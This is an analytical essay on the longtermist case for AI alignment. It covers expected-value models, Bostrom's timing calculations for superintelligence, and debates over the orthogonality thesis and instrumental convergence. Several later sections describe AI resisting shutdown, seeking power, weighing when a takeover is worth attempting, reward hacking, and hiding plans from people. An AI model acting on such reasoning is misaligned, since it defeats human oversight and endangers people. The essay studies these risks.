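# Aligning Advanced AI to Secure Humanity's Long-Term Potential, and the Question of Whose Values Count

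## The argument and the objection to it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Some longtermist philosophers conclude that AI alignment, the work of making advanced AI share human values, is among the most important things anyone can do, because the whole future of civilisation may depend on whether it succeeds. Critics answer that "human values" and "humanity's potential" have no agreed meaning, so anyone who accepts the argument ends up favouring some particular people's values and interests, quite possibly without noticing.

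### Terms

"Long-term" means much longer here than in politics. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines the far future as everything from about a century after a decision onwards. Its thesis goes beyond the definition above, holding that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. For example, a government could spend money on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or on searching the sky for asteroids on course for Earth. The bednets would almost certainly do more good over the next few years. A longtermist may still favour the search, since an asteroid big enough to end the species would also prevent every life that might have come afterwards.

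Those possible lives are a large part of what longtermists mean by humanity's long-term potential, the set of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants, including ones that spread beyond Earth. Ord (2020) points out in *The Precipice* that humanity is about 200,000 years old, while the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. Greaves and MacAskill compare present-day humanity to a teenager choosing what to study, for whom enjoying the course matters less than how the choice affects the rest of their life.

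An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently and drastically curtails that potential. Ord's other examples are a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers and a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age that eventually ended would be terrible and would not qualify. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has a stranger case, in which no disaster seems to occur at all. Machines replace biological minds and run a wealthy, capable civilisation, but they have no conscious experience, so there is nobody around to enjoy the wealth. (Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. A society that could still choose a splendid future, but almost certainly never will, has kept the potential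 and lost most of the expected value.)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In the pages on AI reproduced in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord introduces the idea through AlphaZero, a program the company DeepMind built in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess from scratch, reaching grandmaster level in four hours, and the same algorithm also learned Go. An AGI would extend this versatility beyond board games to work such as engineering, law, persuasion and AI research.

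"Alignment" has two meanings, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. One is intent alignment, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines as an AI trying to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano classifies a system by what it is trying to do, so an aligned AI can still get things wrong. If it buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, it is aligned but mistaken. A misaligned system works at cross purposes with people. Christiano's example on the podcast AXRP (2021) is an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run. He deliberately excludes from his definition the problem of working out which thing is right.

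Value alignment addresses that problem. A value-aligned AI acts on values or principles that are right or justified, not only on its operator's wishes. Greaves and MacAskill describe a case that shows how far value alignment and intent alignment can diverge. An authoritarian leader, whose country has built superintelligence first, has a system learn his goals from his speech and behaviour, and gives it control of society before he dies. If the system faithfully carries out those goals, it is a clear example of intent alignment, but nobody who finds the goals vile would call it value-aligned.

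### The argument in five premises

The argument took shape over about two decades, in several people's writing. Its steps are these:

1. The future could hold vast value.
2. Protecting that value matters more than almost anything else.
3. Advanced AI is likely to decide whether that value ever comes about.
4. AI aligned with human values would bring it about, and misaligned AI would not.
5. Work done now can change which of these happens.

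The conclusion is that alignment is a leading moral priority. ("A leading" one, because nothing in the premises rules out that work on pandemics or nuclear war does as much good per dollar.)

Premises 1 and 2 come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which has very little to do with AI. He estimated how many lives a civilisation spread across the local supercluster of galaxies could support, and concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. Greaves and MacAskill also credit the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2013, from somewhat broader assumptions, that what matters most is humanity's long-term trajectory. Bostrom's 2012 paper adds reasons that a non-utilitarian could accept, such as a duty to hand on what earlier generations left us, and turns the conclusion into a rule he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of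 an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The "almost" in premise 2 reflects his caution that Maxipok is a rule of thumb at best, since there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. The underlying moral idea, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that how much an event matters does not depend on when it happens.

Greaves and MacAskill trace the idea behind premise 3, that advanced AI could be a turning point in history, to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who wrote about it in the 1950s and 1960s. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book gives his comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Ours would similarly come to depend on a superintelligence, though we have the advantage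 of making the first move. Ord is more guarded, and writes only that it should not surprise us if events around the arrival of AGI determine how the long-term future goes. The "likely" in premise 3 is closer to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which describes superintelligence as likely to be influential and long-lasting. Greaves and MacAskill expect it to last because software can copy itself indefinitely and does not age.

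Premise 4 makes two claims, and Ord supports one much better than the other. He argues at length that misaligned AI would ruin the future, because a sufficiently intelligent system that maximises the wrong reward has reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and take control from people who would interfere. He says less about what aligned AI would achieve. He writes that it could help protect us from other existential risks and may make the future brighter than anything we could manage without it, which is weaker than the premise's claim about what it would do. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks a flourishing future is unlikely by default even if humanity avoids catastrophe, and wants advanced AI to have good values of its own as well as being corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. However, the conclusion requires less than premise 4 claims. Alignment is a priority as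 long as aligned AI would leave the future much better than misaligned AI would.

Premise 5 has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they use estimates that they consider cautious. They assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on bednets. Premise 5 is most open to challenge on the 1% figure, which rests only on Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement, while the 0.1% draws on surveys of researchers.

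### Fearing AI without longtermism

Worrying about AI does not require premises 1 and 2, because practically every moral view objects to a catastrophe that kills everyone alive. In 2003, Bostrom estimated how much would be lost through extinction on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He put the loss at about 40 years of life for each of some six billion people, leaving aside the chance that people now living might survive long enough to share in the wealth of a galactic civilisation. He thought this was in the same range as the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, extinction is a very important concern but not the dominating one.

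On those terms, the strength of the case for alignment depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation from Greaves and MacAskill's figures shows. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive when it strikes, and we ignore everyone who might have come later, then spending $1 billion to lower a 0.1% risk by 0.001 percentage points saves 80,000 lives in expectation. That is $12,500 a life, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the risk is instead 5%, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that they cite, and the same money removes the same share of it, the cost falls to $250 a life, far less than with bednets.

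People who think the danger is large can prioritize alignment for the sake of those who would be alive when a catastrophe happened. The case for alignment depends on longtermism when the risk is small, or when the catastrophe would leave people alive under a bad regime that lasts for millions of years. A *Book Review* of *The Precipice* describes longtermists as taking such risks even more seriously than someone who simply does not want to die. A critic who refutes premise 1 or 2 therefore removes one reason for working on AI safety, but not the ordinary reason of protecting people who would be alive at the time.

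### Four questions in the objection

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at DeepMind, divides alignment into a technical problem, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative problem, which values to encode. Gabriel also asks who has the right to decide, and whether there is a way to stop some people from simply imposing their views on others. Longtermists know about this difficulty. The Global Priorities Institute, which published Greaves and MacAskill's paper, asks what, specifically, AI should be aligned with in its research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*. But the complaint that alignment favours "somebody's values" conflates four questions, which cast doubt on different premises.

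One question is whose values AI should be aligned with. Premise 4 mentions "human values" as though the phrase referred to something definite. Christiano's example had one operator with one preference about fruit, but Ord concedes that humanity consists of many people whose values differ and change, and who are often unsure what their values are. Even for a single person, Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI might align with, including instructions, intentions, interests and values. If "human values" doesn't refer to anything definite, premise 4 is still too vague for anyone to say whether it is true.

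Who chooses the values is a separate question, because people with no right to impose a set of values might still pick a good one. It bears mainly on premise 5, since particular researchers and companies do the "work done now". Gabriel points out that even if an AI learns values from human behaviour, somebody still has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data and whether to leave out, say, the manifestly unethical. If premise 3 is also right, those decisions could last as long as civilisation does. The question of who chooses may also affect premise 4. MacAskill sets aside whether a great future intrinsically requires a just or legitimate process, and a critic who thinks it does will deny that good values are enough to bring such a future about.

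The question of who benefits mostly challenges premise 2. A society that spends $100 on AI safety has $100 less for bednets. People in malarial regions lose that protection, while most of the expected gain goes to people who do not exist yet. Greaves and MacAskill begin by measuring value as total welfare, which can be enormous regardless of who receives it, though they go on to argue that their case survives if the worse off get extra weight. Some of the benefit could also go, much sooner, to companies that are building AI. Greaves and MacAskill include labs within Google DeepMind and OpenAI in their list of organisations that work on AI safety, so a society that accepted the argument might well direct money and prestige to those companies.

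Premise 1 assumes a picture of a good future, which raises the question of whose picture it is. The same question arises for premise 4, because claiming that aligned AI would realise the future's value requires some idea of what that value is. Bostrom accepts that existential risk is partly an evaluative notion. For example, a civilisation might stay on Earth, stop developing technology a little above today's level, and live contentedly until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Bostrom classifies this as permanent stagnation, one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe, and considers it comparable in seriousness to extinction. A definition of technological maturity is enough to classify the outcome this way, but not to show that it is a loss, which depends on what people ought to want. Someone who thinks a modest life on one planet is the best humanity could hope for would, by following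 Maxipok, be working to prevent the future they consider best.

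## Why the size of the future is said to favour safety over speed

The first half of *Astronomical Waste*, the source of premises 1 and 2, reads like a case for hurrying. Stars are giving off unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people living good lives, so an enormous number of potential lives are lost every year that nobody settles the surrounding galaxies. Bostrom later argues that a utilitarian who takes this loss seriously should care far more about safety than about speed.

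### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom estimates the loss by assuming that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. With very advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might get 10⁴² computing operations per second out of each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the computing power from all the stars could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, he also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans. It assumes ten billion people around each star, or 10²³ in total, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

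The argument assumes that these lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present-day lives usually are. He also assumes that a happy life is worth just as much if it comes later or if many other people are happy too. Someone who cares about friendship, character or art as well as pleasure can accept these assumptions. Someone who values variety, and thinks that each extra billion people adds less of it, still reaches a similar result as long as some significant part of what they value keeps adding up as the population grows.

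A utilitarian has reason to speed up technology, but more reason to prevent extinction, because a delay would lose only part of the future and extinction would lose all of it. Suppose that a settled civilisation would last a billion years. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of the total, about the same expected loss as lowering the probability of ever getting there by one percentage point. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. The delays that anyone could realistically cause would last only years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

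In this last step, the choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future lasts compared with the delay. The 10³⁸ figure doesn't affect it, because the losses from delay and from extinction both scale with population. Population does matter when the alternative is a quite different use of money, such as bednets.

### How big the future has to be

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on bednets with spending on AI safety, and on their figures AI safety does far more good. It is more useful to ask how small the future would have to be for bednets to do more. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on nets saves 250,000 people. If the same money spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, as they assume, it does equally well in expectation when the future contains 25 billion lives. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people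 would be born in less than two centuries.

So the expected-value case for AI safety doesn't require humanity to settle other galaxies, though it does require the estimate of one in 100,000 to be about right. If Greaves and MacAskill have overestimated the effect of the money a thousandfold, the future must contain 25 trillion lives for the case to hold. The case also treats a life that never begins as a loss equal to the death of a child from malaria, which a person-affecting view denies.

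### What happens if the danger never goes away

How many lives to expect depends on how long civilisation will last, and so on the risks it will face after this one. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), uses a very simple model to show how much turns on this. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of a catastrophe that ends everything of value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

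v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20%, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, a total of v/r. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

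With f at 10%, the gain is 0.1v, a tenth of one century's value. Even eliminating this century's risk altogether would gain only v. The gain does not depend on r, because a higher r means that there is more risk to remove but also that the future afterwards is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. So on this model, perhaps surprisingly, safety work is worth no more in a more dangerous world.

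Many people who are very worried about existential risk, however, believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect a future worth 10,000v instead of 5v. The same 10% cut, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it gains 200v, which is 2,000 times as much as before.

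The size of that gain depends on how soon the perils end, and on how safe the world becomes. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before falling to 0.01%, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains about 27v. If it lasts for fifty, the gain is back to about 0.1v. And if the perils end after this century but the risk only falls to 1%, the gain is 2v. Putting these rates together with Greaves and MacAskill's one in 100,000, and allowing ten billion lives to a century, gives a price for each life:

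| Risk in each later century | Lives expected if humanity survives this century | Cost per life through AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | $100 |
| 0.01% | 100 trillion | $1 |

With bednets at $4,000, AI safety is more cost-effective in every row. In the top row, however, it is better only by a factor of two, and a guess about what $1 billion can do could easily be off by more than that. Only the bottom row supports the claim that AI safety "matters more than almost anything else".

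A longtermist can reply that they don't have to be sure about the time of perils. If they give it a 10% chance, and otherwise expect a 20% risk forever, the expected gain from the 10% cut is still about 20v. That possibility would contribute less than the 0.1v they can count on anyway only if their credence in it fell below about one in 2,000. I think this is a good reply if one is willing to base the decision on the less likely hypothesis, but it means that nearly all the value of safety work depends on a claim about later centuries that someone has to support with evidence.

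Another reply is that v won't stay constant, because a civilisation that spreads will be worth more each century. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries (v, 2v, 3v and so on), then at a permanent 20% risk the 10% cut gains 0.5v. If it grows with the cube, which is about the fastest growth a civilisation expanding in all directions could sustain, the gain is 60v. But cubic growth from today would make the next century eight times as valuable as this one, and humanity is not about to expand that quickly. The supercluster is over 100 million light years across, so reaching the far side would take at least a million centuries, and a civilisation facing a 20% risk each century would almost certainly not survive that long.

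This is one of the mistakes in moral mathematics that Thorstad accuses longtermists of making. The percentage point in *Astronomical Waste* refers to cumulative risk, the chance that civilisation fails at any time before its potential is realised, but safety work today mostly affects the risk in this century. For humanity to have a little over a one-in-three chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average no more than about one in ten million per century. Thorstad also points out that the number of people a region could support is not the number who will live there, since birth rates are falling in most of the world today for reasons other than lack of room.

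### Aligned AI as the end of the perils

Aligned AI is often proposed as the way to bring the risk down that far and keep it there. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could presumably follow people to Mars. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and keep civilisation from going off course. He thinks existential risk is likely to rise without it.

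If so, premise 2 depends on premises 3 and 4. The 10% cut is worth 200v only if aligned AI can make later centuries that safe. A critic who expects aligned AI to leave people fighting each other with better weapons would value the cut at about 0.1v. The same applies to other causes, such as preventing a pandemic this century, which saves an enormous future if AI will later end the danger, and otherwise saves about as much as Thorstad's model allows.

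The acceptable delay also shrinks if waiting is itself dangerous. When Bostrom wrote in 2003 that one percentage point of safety was worth a delay of ten million years, he treated the delay as harmless. But if the risk of some other catastrophe is 20% a century, each year without aligned AI carries about a 0.22% risk, so an extra percentage point of safety justifies waiting about four and a half years if the launch would otherwise be nearly certain to succeed. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of switching on a superintelligence. In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the other risk accumulates. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish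 actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Counting only the people alive now

Bostrom recognised in 2003 that the argument for safety over speed might not hold if different interests counted. On a person-affecting view, the 10³⁸ possible lives give no reason for action. Nor, for the most part, do the people of the far future, even if some people will exist then whatever we do, because any large decision changes who has children with whom, and so who is born. People now alive, however, have a reason to want the technology quickly, before they die of old age, and Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in time for them at less than, say, 1%. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance speed against safety when they conflict, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

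The 2026 paper does the balancing for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette in favour of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live. If an aligned superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once with a probability x that everyone dies increases life expectancy if

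(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%. If the technology adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk is about 33%. The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life also becomes twice as good, the limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

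A risk can break even in this sense without being acceptable, although Bostrom heads his tables of these figures "Acceptable AI-risk". He observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though the bet exactly breaks even in expected years. He also writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Replying to comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view.

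### How long to wait

A choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also lets people wait while safety research makes progress. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and let the risk shrink at a continuous rate k. (If it falls by 10% a year, k is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.) Expected remaining life is longest if the launch comes after

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if that is negative. With 40 and 1,400 years as before, the best delays are:

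| Risk falls each year by | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Launching at once can give the average person a better chance of reaching the long life than waiting a year, even if the launch has a 50% chance of killing everybody and researchers are still making progress. With 40 years of life expectancy, that person has about a one-in-40 chance of dying during the wait. This takes 1.25 percentage points off a 50% chance of reaching the long life, while the year's research adds only half a point. Very fast progress also keeps delays short, because most of the work is soon done.

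The two ways of counting give very different answers when the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Existing people do best by waiting 8 months and launching at a risk of almost 19%. Someone who counts all possible future people, and expects aligned AI to end a background risk of 20% a century, should wait about 21 years, until the risk is down to 2%. If there is no background risk and the future lasts a billion years, as in the reasoning of 2003, the wait is about 160 years and the risk at launch is about one in a hundred million, though safety research surely wouldn't keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for that long. The size of the future favours safety in both of the longer calculations, but the length of the wait depends heavily on the background risk.

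Bostrom says that his qualitative results survive various changes to the assumptions, but the break-even risk is much more sensitive to them. If people value each later year of their own lives 3% less than the year before, which is his middle discount rate, the break-even risk in his model falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are then worth very little. With a 50% risk and no prospect of progress, the best policy changes from launching immediately to never launching. If life also becomes twice as good after the launch, the break-even risk rises back to 72%.

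He also considers when a pause would do the most good. Researchers can learn more about safety once they have the finished system to test, so he supposes that safety progress is fastest just after AGI becomes possible, then slows. On those assumptions, it often makes sense to hurry towards AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, the work could move to military projects or less careful countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

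### What existing people want

Critics most often object that existing people care about more than their remaining life-years. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom accepts this. He had considered love for children and grandchildren, which favours waiting, but thought that love for parents and grandparents might roughly cancel it out. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue, which he left for a separate analysis.

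Oliver Habryka, in the same discussion, thinks that wish is very strong. He says practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those now alive went on to have happy lives. Bostrom answers that governments spend much less on the distant future than on amenities for current citizens, and often leave future generations with their debts. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not find extinction uniquely bad. The evidence on spending and attitudes shows that people don't weigh future generations equally with themselves, but Habryka never claimed they did. He objects that the model gives humanity's survival no weight at all, when hardly anyone is that indifferent.

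Habryka also argues that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tenuous hopes of immortality. That is a little unfair, since on Bostrom's figures the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 2.9%. But by the same reasoning, a medieval king with a 5% chance of obtaining an elixir of immortality and a 95% chance of ending the human race should have gone ahead, and people alive today would probably never have been born.

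The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is angrier, and thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He suspects that most people, if offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, would think the question insane. His main objection is that a heart patient can consent to an operation, whereas a few companies or governments could make the decision about AI for everybody. He grants that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring a solid majority of the world's population instead. Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that one can work out the consequences of an operation for a patient without claiming the right to decide for them. That defends making the calculation, but doesn't answer Haggstrom's objection to acting on it without consent.

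In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that the risk of doom can be read more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies at the launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Many people who could just about imagine taking the gamble for themselves would regard the certain killing as mass murder.

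The basic model also omits outcomes worse than death. A commenter called cousin_it worries that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there is a 10% chance of this, and 1,400 years of servitude would be as bad as 1,400 years of ordinary life would be good, the break-even risk of extinction drops from 97% to 77%, because each percentage point of servitude risk lowers the tolerable extinction risk by two points. Bostrom, by contrast, suggests that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100%, since it is far from certain that a misaligned system would kill everyone, but this follows only if the survivors have lives worth living.

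Other commenters ask why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Better medicine or cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, might save some of the same people without risking everyone else. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would be a reason to wait. He thinks it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years if it became clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. But he is doubtful about relying on either, because hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and longevity research has been slow.

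People who care only about their own remaining years would still disagree about when to launch. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to favour an earlier launch than young people with comfortable lives because they have little time to wait, and the poor to do so because they have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worse off therefore strengthens his case for speed. But he assumes that everyone who survives gets the treatment, and leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country, or the people who build the system, would benefit more than others. If 1% of survivors got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the break-even risk would be 25%, and the other 99% would run that risk without gaining any years.

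## Why advanced AI is said to settle the long-term future

To keep the risk of catastrophe tiny for millions of centuries, aligned AI would have to control much of what happens in the world. The same amount of control could keep a bad regime in place for just as long. Premise 3 depends on this idea, and there are two accounts of how a bad outcome could become permanent. In one, a capable AI with the wrong goals takes power from people. In the other, some people keep power and use AI to make sure nobody ever takes it from them.

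### An AI with the wrong goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nothing guarantees a superintelligence will be wise or care about the things wise people care about. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A system could be extremely skilled at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

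Even a very intelligent machine might not see that its goal was pointless. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly without being able to grasp them.

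The thesis is only about which agents are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. On likelihood, Bostrom suggests that an AI that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but he doesn't argue for this at any length.

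His other thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why an AI with such a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous. He thinks almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to stay in existence, keep its goals from changing, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, nobody has changed its goal, and it has more computers. Even a modest goal may not limit this. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, go on building instruments to check that there are 32, as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

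People use energy and materials that the AI could use, and they might switch it off, so in many situations it would have a reason to get rid of them. It might cooperate with people, but only for as long as that produced more digits of pi. But Bostrom notes that an agent with rivals of similar strength may find that expansion isn't worthwhile, and that it might even change its own final goals, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

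### From useful subgoals to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as resources, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

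An argument for expecting a takeover needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the points about pi and paperclips mostly support Goal Realization. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to think an AI would care so little about everything else that it would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

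An obvious objection is that a misaligned AI wouldn't share Thorstad's scruples. He replies that "misaligned" is far too broad a term, since it would include a harmless AI that attached slightly too much value to people drinking green tea. The danger comes from an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so highly that it outweighs any harm to people.

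Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, which was not the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would act because, as Thorstad accepts, a system planning to disempower people would be unlikely to tell us. However, it does show that GPT-4o could interpret a badly worded aim roughly as a person would, which the tomato agent could not do.

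Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Suppose that shutting down leads an agent to one permanent state, and staying on lets it choose among three others. If all four states are equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is best in three cases out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. If the values in any assignment are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping more choices open as favour keeping fewer.

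Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most of the shuffled versions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the whole problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same and not be tempted. In the second case, the number of states in Dreamland is weak evidence of what an agent will do, and so is the fact that shutdown is a single state.

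Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values shows which values it could easily have had. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't just luck that he doesn't have the opposite preference. Adding the many other terrible things he could do to her greatly increases the number of permutations in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one. An AI trained on a lot of reasonable, if imperfect, data may be in a similar position.

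*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that Thorstad attacks. Tarsney defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that, under some precise definitions of "wider", an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the option that gives it more power. But many options can't be ranked this way. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome will mostly want the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please will want the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes.

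Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this difficulty, because an agent that maximises expected utility can't do better than having it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Whether an agent would gamble on getting it depends on what the agent expects otherwise. For example, let 1 be the value to an agent of getting everything it wants, and 0 the value of trying to seize power and failing. An agent that expects 0.3 from cooperating with people should try once its chance of success is above 30%, while one that expects 0.95 should wait until the chance is above 95%. An agent that cares somewhat about people would value a successful takeover at less than 1, so it might never be worth trying.

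Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about an AI that could dominate the world than about one with many rivals, for which a bid for power would be very risky. He doesn't argue that the goals of real systems will be anything like random. On both his account and Thorstad's, then, the danger of a takeover still depends on what training does to an AI's goals, which no definition or theorem can settle.

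Thorstad shows that some leading arguments don't establish that a wide range of AI agents would be likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power. Someone who accepts all of his criticism could still reasonably put the risk at 0.1% or higher, and Greaves and MacAskill assumed only 0.1% in their calculations. At 0.1%, though, the case for alignment would again rest on longtermism.

### How far current models share human values

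By early 2026, some researchers had become much less worried about the goals that training produces. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for optimism is that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they pick up an understanding of human values before anyone tries to teach them. Another is that companies have improved their models gradually, which has let researchers learn from their mistakes. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in a September 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, writing that today's language models seem more law-abiding and more concerned for humans than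 most humans are.

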